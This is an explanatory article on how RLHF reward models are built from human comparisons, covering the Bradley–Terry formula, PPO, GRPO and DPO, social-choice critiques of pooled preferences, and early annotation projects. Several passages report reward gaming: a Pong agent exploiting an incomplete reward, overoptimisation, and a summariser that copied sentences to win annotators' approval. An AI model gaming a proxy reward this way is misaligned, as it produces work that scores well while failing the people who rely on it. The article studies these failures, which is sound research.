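# How reward signals and reward models are defined, sourced and validated in preference-based training

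## How human comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People can say which of two answers to a question they prefer, even though nobody has a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone. Developers collect many such choices, fit a second model that predicts them by giving each answer a numerical score, and train the language model to write answers that score higher. The method became widely known in late 2022 through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with it. It remains a standard part of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on web text.

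Training a model to get higher scores improves it only if higher-scoring answers are better. Otherwise, the model becomes good at something else, and researchers can't tell this from the score alone.

### The pipeline

OpenAI described the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on InstructGPT, and later used this recipe to train ChatGPT. Lambert treats it as canonical in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

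Training starts from a language model that can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. OpenAI fine-tuned this model on about 13,000 prompts to imitate answers written by its contractors. The fine-tuned model is the starting policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

The policy then generated several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and annotators (the people who compare or rate answers to produce training labels) ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer the annotator preferred.

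OpenAI then built the reward model by taking a fine-tuned language model, removing the final layer that outputs word probabilities, and training the rest to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's. In the last stage, the policy answered another 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the policy towards answers with high scores. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat the process.

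Scoring answers with a reward model saves money. A policy may need scores for hundreds of thousands of answers during training, far more than people could read. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that a learned reward model cut the number of human judgments their systems needed by a factor of roughly 1,000.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

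To fit scores to choices, the developer needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B to the same prompt. The model then gives the probability that an annotator prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. A is predicted to win 50% of the time when the gap is 0, 73% when A's score is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who wins. The two formulas differ only in scale, with a gap of 1 corresponding to about 174 Elo points.

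The reward model's loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator made:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scored answer | Loss if the annotator chose it | Loss if the annotator chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
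| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

A confident prediction lowers the loss only slightly when it is right but raises it a lot when it is wrong. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer answer A, a reward model that gives A a lead of 1 has an average loss of 0.58 on their labels. Widening the lead to 2 raises the average to 0.67, because the loss on the 27 dissenting labels rises by more in total than the loss on the other 73 falls. The average loss is lowest when the lead matches the split in the vote, and it never reaches zero where annotators disagree.

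The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as −20 and −21, and a single score has no meaning on its own. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores until the contractors' own written answers averaged 0. The formula also treats a choice as nearly certain when the gap is large enough, but tired people still make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that annotators choose at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any preference at 95%.

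### What training does with a score

If the policy simply chased the highest score, it would drift towards answers unlike any that the annotators had judged, where the reward model's predictions are least reliable. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With π for the current policy and π₀ for the starting one, training maximises

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

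The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is computed by sampling answers from the current policy and averaging the logarithm of how much more likely each has become since the start. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 from its score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

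The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 1 point higher, a β of 1 means the ideal policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, the same rate at which annotators prefer it. With a β of 0.1, the ratio becomes about 22,000 to 1, so the policy almost never gives the other answer, even though more than a quarter of annotators preferred it.

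Several algorithms push a policy towards this optimum. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which predates its use on language models. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. The actual score minus the expected score is called the advantage. PPO makes the words of an answer more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO's limit on each step. Once the probability of a choice has moved outside a narrow band around its old value, say 20% up or down, moving it further in that round does not improve the objective.

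The DeepSeek paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value function. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in the paper's experiments), and the algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, as do scores of 20, 30, 30 and 40. This suits a reward model trained on comparisons, because its training data also show only how answers to the same prompt rank against each other.

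The DeepSeek team also found that, on two sets of mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model's most frequent answer over many attempts, but not the chance that at least one attempt was right. They concluded that training had mostly moved probability towards correct answers that the model could already produce.

In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. The model's weights don't change. Since the procedure only selects among the model's own answers, it stays fairly close to the starting policy. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence between the two is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. Going from 16 samples to 64 quadruples the computation and raises that bound from 1.84 to 3.17. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the winning answers,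 a technique called rejection sampling, which Lambert describes as the most basic form of RLHF.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Its starting point is the formula for the ideal policy above. If a given score determines the ideal policy, then one can run the formula backwards and ask what score a given policy would be ideal for. Rafailov and colleagues show that the answer is

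r(x, y) = β × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt x

where y is the answer. The extra term involves a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, and in that gap the term cancels. What remains, β times the log of how much more likely the answer has become, is the implicit reward. DPO puts it into the same loss that a reward model would use and adjusts the policy directly.

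Before training changes the policy, every implicit reward is zero and the loss on every pair is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, with β at 0.1, the gap between their implicit rewards is 0.14, the predicted preference is 53%, and the loss falls to 0.63. A predicted preference of 73% requires the odds between the two answers to shift by a factor of about 22,000, but for an answer of 200 words, a change of about 5% in the probability of each word is enough. Each update gives more weight to pairs whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

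In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO-based training on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue. It caught on once developers found that it needed a lower learning rate, and Lambert credits it with a wave of openly released models from late 2023. He also reports that methods based on reinforcement learning have continued to prevail despite their cost. Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas PPO and GRPO learn from scores on answers the policy has just written.

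### Three meanings of "reward"

Writers on RLHF use "reward" for the quality the developer cares about, the choice an annotator recorded, and the number the reward model outputs. These can rank the same answers differently. For example, an annotator may pick a wrong answer because it is persuasive, while a reward model trained on other people's choices scores it below the alternative.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of reward. The ground-truth reward is a function that exactly captures the intended behaviour, and developers rarely have access to it. The proxy reward is the function that training maximises. A reward error is any case where the two differ.

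The usual test of a reward model is ranking accuracy, the share of labelled comparisons in which the model gives the annotator's preferred answer the higher score. Shang and colleagues define a general version in which each example has one preferred answer and several rejected ones, and the model must score the preferred answer above all of them. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy with one rejected answer and 25% with three. Only the order of the scores matters, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 4.

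Their definition assumes that the preferred answer is better. In practice, people supply the labels, so ranking accuracy measures how well the reward model predicts their choices. Lambert calls such accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book. InstructGPT's reward models reached 72.4% accuracy on the annotators whose labels had trained them. When OpenAI held out each group of annotators in turn and tested on that group, accuracy was 69.6%. Annotators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, which helps explain why neither figure is higher. The small drop is good evidence that the reward models had learned something more general than the habits of particular annotators, but it doesn't show whether the annotators were right.

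### Other sources of reward

The reward model described so far outputs only a number and is called a scalar reward model. Its output is one kind of reward signal, which is any number used in training to rate an answer. Scalar models take little compute to run and work for any kind of prompt, but they don't explain their scores. *C2* (2026), a paper on reward modelling, summarises earlier findings that these models are sensitive to superficial features of an answer and do poorly on material unlike their training data.

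A generative reward model is a language model that writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. The developer then converts the verdict into a choice or a score. People can read the reasoning, but generating it takes more computation than producing a single number.

A rubric splits the judgment into a written list of criteria, and a judge, usually another language model, marks whether an answer meets each one. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) scores an answer by the weighted average of these yes-or-no marks. Suppose a prompt asks for a short email requesting a refund, and the rubric gives weight 3 to stating the order number, 2 to a polite tone and 1 to staying under 100 words. A rude but brief email with the order number scores 4 out of 6, or 0.67. The marks show that it lost points for tone, whereas a scalar model gives only the score. The score still depends on the quality of the rubric and the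 judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes the strong dependence on the verifier, and *C2* adds that the rubric itself may be incomplete or misleading.

For some tasks, a program can check the output by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running code against a set of tests. Developers call these verifiable rewards, and they need no annotators. Shang and colleagues point out that the usual checks in mathematics ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer, and that tests for code are always incomplete. A verifiable reward is therefore also a proxy, though usually a closer one.

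*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) contrasts preference-based reward models, which apply almost anywhere but are opaque, with verifiable rewards, which are reliable but need an outcome that a program can check. Developers increasingly combine the two. For example, the final training stage of DeepSeek's R1, a model trained mainly to reason, used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and preference-based reward models for general requests.

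### Where the method came from

The statistical method is much older than language models. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model for turning pairwise comparisons into a ranking. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same idea for tournament results in the 1920s.

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind brought learning from human comparisons into modern reinforcement learning in 2017. Their annotators watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which clip showed better behaviour. The researchers asked for comparisons because people compared clips more consistently than they gave them absolute scores. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. On the Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results, and in Qbert the system never got past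 the first level. A robot also learned to do a backflip, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons in under an hour (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*).

In the Atari experiments, the researchers could check the learned reward against the true one, which was the game's score. Later work on tasks such as summarizing and giving advice had no such score.

The move to language began with *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Annotators picked the best of four continuations of a text, the researchers built the reward model on top of the language model, and a KL penalty kept the policy near its starting point. Over the next three years, researchers applied the approach to summarization, question answering with a web browser and, in InstructGPT, general instruction following. In OpenAI's own evaluation, annotators preferred the answers of the largest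 InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time.

### Two gaps

That 85% is a share of annotators' choices, so it measures quality only to the extent that those choices track quality. This is the first gap, between quality and label, and OpenAI's own account shows two reasons for it. The annotators had not written the prompts and had to guess what the users wanted. They also put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the reward model's training data, but in the final evaluation OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what it really cared about.

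The second gap is between the labels and the behaviour that training produces, and it can exist even when every label is right. In one version of their experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, from a perfect simulated judge instead of a person. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the policy had moved on to situations that the early comparisons did not cover. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented this. In language models, the same kind of failure, in which the score keeps rising after quality stops improving, is called overoptimisation. Evidence that one gap has been closed may not show that the other has, since better annotators would not have prevented the failure in Pong and newer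 comparisons would not have helped OpenAI's contractors know what users meant.

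## Theory: what a score learned from comparisons represents

Fitting scores to choices gives every answer a number, even if no single number describes what the annotators think. The number has a clear meaning under the Bradley–Terry assumptions, but it means something else when annotators' preferences differ or form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

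The model assumes that each answer to a prompt has one score and that annotators choose by comparing scores, with random errors that follow a logistic distribution and are independent from one choice to the next. Because scores are numbers, preferences must be transitive, so if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. The model also treats annotators as interchangeable, so it doesn't matter who labelled which pair.

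These assumptions constrain percentages as well as order. If annotators choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, both score gaps are 1, so they must choose A over C 88% of the time. Suppose instead that half the annotators see no difference between the three answers and pick at random, while the other half score them 8, 4 and 0. Each annotator follows the formula exactly. Together they choose A over B 74% of the time and B over C 74% of the time, which implies 89% for A over C. The actual figure is 75%, so no set of three scores fits this group.

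Preferences can also form a cycle. If three annotators rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Social choice theorists, who study ways of combining individual preferences, call this a Condorcet cycle. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the reward model predicts a 50% chance that either answer in a pair is preferred, even though every pair has a 2–1 majority. One person's preferences can also form a cycle, for example if they judge one pair on accuracy and the next on tone.

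Lambert traces the use of a single score to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They proved that a person whose preferences obey a few axioms, such as transitivity, acts as if maximising the expected value of one number. Lambert argues that preferences in RLHF meet essentially none of the axioms, because they change during labelling, depend on how the question is framed and combine many qualities into one judgment.

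Even scores that fit the comparisons well may not show how much annotators disagree. A 73% preference for A may mean that every annotator leans slightly towards A, or that 73% of them firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B. Both groups produce the same data if each annotator labels the pair once and the developer discards their names.

### Which scores fit the same data

Even when all the assumptions hold, many reward functions fit the same choices. Predictions depend only on the difference in reward between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves them unchanged, and the constant can differ for each prompt. If a reward model gives 4 to a recipe and 1 to tax advice written for a different prompt, the comparisons don't support the conclusion that the recipe is the better answer.

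The constant doesn't affect the usual training objective, because it adds the same amount whichever answer the policy writes. It does matter if the developer compares raw scores across prompts, for example by keeping only answers that score above 2 for further fine-tuning.

The assumed noise in annotators' choices sets the unit of the score. The chance that an annotator chooses answer A over answer B is taken to be a logistic function of s × (u(A) − u(B)), where u is how much they value an answer and s is how sharply they choose. Comparisons reveal only the product of s and u, because doubling u and halving s changes no prediction. A score gap of 1 may therefore reflect a small difference in value that is easy to see or a large one that is hard to see. A typo that everyone notices can produce a bigger gap than a dangerous error in medical advice that most annotators miss.

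This problem does not affect best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. It does affect training with a KL penalty, because doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty weight β. A developer can undo that change by doubling β, but no choice of β undoes an uneven stretch, such as turning scores of 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 4. Ranking accuracy also depends only on order, so two reward models with identical accuracy can train different policies.

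Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable under various kinds of data, even when the data is unlimited. They studied sequences of actions in which each action earns some reward. If annotators compare whole sequences with logistic errors of a known scale, the comparisons determine the total reward of each sequence up to a shared constant, but not how that total is divided among the steps. In a language model's answer, one could add reward at one word and subtract the same amount at the next without changing any comparison. If annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts.

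Skalse and colleagues also found that noisy annotators reveal more than perfect ones. An annotator who never errs picks A over B whether A is slightly or vastly better, so their choices reveal only an order. An order isn't enough to choose between, for example, a policy that always gives a decent answer and one that gives an excellent or a terrible answer with equal probability. If annotators err more often on close calls, how often they err also shows how close the call was. But Skalse and colleagues stress that this extra information depends on the exact form of noise assumed, and that real annotators are unlikely to match it.

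### Pooling annotators produces a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator was following. They proved that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below it.

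The proof assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number, since otherwise slightly changing its score would lower the loss. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted chance of beating any given rival, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists, which does not alter the ranking.

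Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Most annotators put A first, and it beats both B and C by 60 to 40. But everyone prefers B to C, which raises B's average win rate to 0.7, compared with 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C. The learned score therefore ranks B first. With A's score set to 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Prediction from the fitted scores |
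|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The reward model scores B above A even though the majority prefers A, and more data from the same annotators would not correct this. B is ahead only because C is among the answers compared, and A would win if the developer removed C. If the developer instead draws both answers in each comparison independently from a language model, the fitted scores put A first when that model writes C less than a fifth of the time and B first when it writes C more often. An answer's score therefore depends partly on which other answers the annotators saw.

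The comparisons cannot show whether B is the wrong winner, because they don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose the 60% majority value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, while the minority value B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. Then A has an average value of 6 and B only 1.4. If the majority instead value A at 1.1 and the minority value B at 10, with everything else unchanged, the averages are 0.66 for A and 4.6 for B. Each group ranks the options the same way in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the order of average values, even from unlimited data.

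The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a few users badly need the information. Training on pooled choices leads the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and greatly harms the rest.

A score learned from pooled comparisons still ranks answers by average value if people's departures from each answer's average are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every answer. Ordinary carelessness may roughly meet this condition. A split between high-income and low-income students does not, because it affects some answers far more than others.

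The Borda count also rewards strategic voting. In the example above, the majority could claim to rank the answers A, C, B, which would lower B's average win rate to 0.4 and put A first. An annotator who knows how the developer will use the labels has a reason to lie about second choices.

### Objections from social choice theory

Social choice theorists judge a voting rule by conditions it should satisfy, called axioms. Two of them appear in most recent work on reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers A to B, A ranks above B. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices on all pairs form a consistent ranking, the rule returns that ranking. The Borda count satisfies the Pareto condition but not the majority condition, as the example with 60% and 40% shows.

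Reward models can do worse than the Borda count because they cannot score each answer independently. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer. They proved that Bradley–Terry training can then violate both conditions, so an answer that everyone thinks is worse can get the higher score. They also designed a rule that satisfies both by counting how many rivals each answer beats by a majority. The rule assumes that each annotator's ranking can be reproduced by some weighted sum of the features.

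Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how a reward model can reverse a preference that all annotators share. When annotators disagree, large score gaps increase the loss because each gap contradicts someone's preference. Training therefore limits the total score difference and assigns most of it to common comparisons and to pairs whose features differ a lot. Reversing two answers with nearly identical features changes the loss very little, so the fit may do so even if everyone agrees on their order.

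Hollender and Kraiczy show that the violation can persist with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded weights. Their counterexample for polynomials needs more answers as the degree rises, from 8 at degree 2 to 112 at degree 10, so flexibility makes the failure harder to construct. They also prove that, under idealised assumptions, evenly spread comparisons restore the Pareto condition for weighted-sum rewards, though the majority condition can still fail.

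It is hard to say how much this matters for deployed models, because the proofs show that bad cases exist but not how often they occur, and developers usually train a reward model's features along with its final layer. Large groups of annotators also rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, since an answer could be worse on both and still score higher.

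Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, let each answer's score deviate from the weighted sum by its own correction and looked for the smallest total correction that satisfies both axioms. When the majority's choices formed a cycle, they dropped enough of those choices to break it. The corrections exist only for answers in the dataset, so a developer can't use them to score new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also adjusted the weights to reduce violations without corrections. On a real dataset that identifies the annotators, this modestly reduced violations, by 16.12% compared with Bradley–Terry training.

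A different criticism concerns how much value the final policy delivers. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value for users to the average value its policy delivers. With a distortion of 5, users might get only a fifth of the achievable value on average. The paper assumes that each user's values lie between 0 and 1 and that each user chooses according to a Bradley–Terry formula based on their own values, with sharpness s.

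Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose s = 10 and 4.8% of users value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and the others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits 50–50, because the minority's near-certain votes for A cancel the majority's slight lean against it. Yet A has about five times the average value of any other answer. If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can find A. The worst case gets worse as choices become sharper, because sharper choices reveal less about how strongly users feel.

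Without a KL limit, the distortion of Bradley–Terry training is at most about s²/4 for large s. At s = 10 this is 25, while a distortion of 5 is unavoidable. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in s. Gölz and colleagues construct an example in which most comparisons involve an answer that the starting policy almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons well at the expense of the others, and the KL limit then forces the policy to choose among the answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. They leave open how large the distortion can get when the compared answers come from the starting policy itself, which is closer to the standard recipe.

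Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use scores, has the lowest possible worst case in their analysis. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of comparisons against those of any other policy within the KL limit. If the limit doesn't affect the result, the method would pick A in the example with 60% and 40%, and an equal mix of all three answers in the Condorcet cycle.

### Replies: keep the disagreement, or defend the Borda count

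A reward model can predict a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning, the model outputs either a mean and a variance or a probability for each of several score levels. A wide spread indicates that people value the answer differently.

They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The model's input did not indicate which instruction applied. In the mean-and-variance version, the answers accounted for a 0.89 share of the variation in value on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data correctly indicated that its labels mixed two standards.

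The spread can also make scoring more cautious. In one test, reward models scored pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful output. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. The version with several score levels did so 32.1% of the time when answers were ranked by its average score, but only 13.4% when they were ranked by the bottom 1% of its predicted range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% either way, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Predicting a distribution therefore reduced these errors only when the ranking was cautious. The test did not cover policies trained on these reward models.

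Another response is to model annotators separately. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes ideal-point models, borrowed from political science, which place people and options in a shared space and assume that each person prefers nearby options. With enough comparisons per person, a developer can estimate each annotator's scores and then decide how to combine them. This requires knowing who made each choice, or at least what type of annotator they were, and the data often lacks that information. The problem of scale also remains, because an annotator who chooses very consistently will appear to care more than one who hesitates, and averaging their scores gives the consistent one more influence.

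Neither approach determines whose preferences should prevail. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this is true of every way of representing disagreement, because weighting people equally, protecting whoever is worst off and letting users choose each express a different moral priority. For example, ranking answers by the bottom of a predicted range comes close to giving a veto to whoever objects most.

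There is also a case for keeping the Borda count. In the example with 60% and 40%, 40% of people rank A last but nobody ranks B last, so a developer who must give everyone the same chatbot could reasonably prefer B. The rule also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to them could be dangerous. Failing an axiom doesn't disqualify the rule, because Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule satisfies even a short list of reasonable axioms. This defence is strongest for the pure Borda count, with evenly sampled comparisons and unrestricted scores, conditions that actual reward models only approximate.

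### Are preferences the right target?

All these proposals try to combine preferences better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong thing to aim for, whether they come from one person or many. It calls the prevailing view "preferentist".

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, in part, that a preference contains too little information. It records that someone ranked A above B, but not whether A was kinder, clearer or more honest. Without the reasons, a developer can't tell how the preference should extend to new cases. People also face choices between values that they cannot put on one scale. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy and facing a severe risk of poverty, or moving to a secure country without political freedom. If the two options were equal, a slightly better job offer in one country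 would settle the matter. For many people it wouldn't, so giving the options equal scores misdescribes the choice.

Preferences also change, sometimes because people adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. An AI system that aims to satisfy preferences may also shape them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up this criticism and argues that current fine-tuning methods still treat preferences as static and uniform across people. Even stable, coherent preferences may be bad, and *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that such preferences frequently drive societies towards dysfunction.

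People may also be answering a different question from the one that matters. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but still think on reflection that it should not do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards.

A defender of RLHF can accept much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves observe that annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not what they personally want. On this reading, RLHF already uses preferences as data for learning a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept single scores for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade time against comfort. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues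 (2026) doubt that annotators always have stable preferences, but they grant that choosing A in 75% of contexts can count as a weak preference worth training on.

Economists have had a similar argument about welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that welfare cannot consist in getting what one prefers, because false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, answers that preferences can still be evidence of well-being, whatever well-being is. Some philosophers defend the stronger view that satisfying a person's informed preferences constitutes their welfare. That view is less useful for RLHF because annotators often lack the relevant information.

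Treating labels as evidence changes how a developer should handle disagreement. If annotators are estimating whether an answer is harmful, some of them may be mistaken, and a majority vote is only as good as the majority's judgment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most exposed to a harm, partly because they tend to know more about it. The evidential defence also needs an argument that the evidence is reliable, and Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, contends that Hausman and McPherson have not fully solved this problem. In RLHF, reliability will vary with the task. An annotator's choice is good evidence about the tone of a poem but poor evidence about a drug interaction they have never heard of. Both choices enter the training data as the same kind of label.

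## How published projects collected preferences from people

Preference labels do not record what annotators knew or what they were instructed to reward, so that information comes from developers' own accounts of their projects. These accounts are best read as case reports, because each describes a procedure that one team used, and few teams ran a second procedure for comparison.

Five projects from 2019 to 2023 set most of the conventions for collecting preferences. OpenAI ran the first three: *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) and InstructGPT. Anthropic followed with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and Meta with *Llama 2* (2023).

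| Project | Who judged | What they saw | How they answered | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Freelancers managed by Scale AI | A text with four continuations or summaries | Picked the best | From 5,000 choices for style, up to 60,000 for summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Contractors from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | A Reddit post with two summaries | Nine-point confidence scale | 64,832 comparisons |
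| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale | A prompt, usually a customer's, with four to nine answers | Rated each answer 1–7, then ranked them, with ties | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts |
| Anthropic, 2022 | US workers on Mechanical Turk, and Upwork contractors | Their own chat with a model, two replies per turn | Eight-point preference scale | About 160,000 comparisons |
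| Llama 2, 2023 | Annotators following Meta's guidelines | Their own prompt with two answers | Forced choice with four strengths | 1,418,091 comparisons |

### What each project changed

In the 2019 project, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues outsourced the labelling to Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators. They gave Scale short instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves. A few trusted annotators labelled benchmark items. Scale mixed the items these annotators agreed on into the freelancers' work and removed freelancers who did badly on them.

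*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that the trained summarisation model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, yet annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers also suspected that some annotators checked mainly for copying because that was quick. They concluded that the annotators' judgements did not match the quality they wanted the model to learn.

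One task in the same project rewarded "positive and happy" continuations of a story, and the instructions told annotators to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. A code change then reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to produce the text that the reward model scored lowest. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model still wrote natural sentences. It soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the story's opening. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested letting any annotator halt a training run, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line. Better labels would not have prevented the problem, because the model had accurately learned what annotators disliked and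 was producing it.

Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with their annotators. They did many comparisons themselves before writing the instructions, and they paid annotators by the hour. During paid training, new annotators sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, then stayed in touch through a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls. To check whether standards were drifting, the team included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries in most batches, and the results stayed roughly constant.

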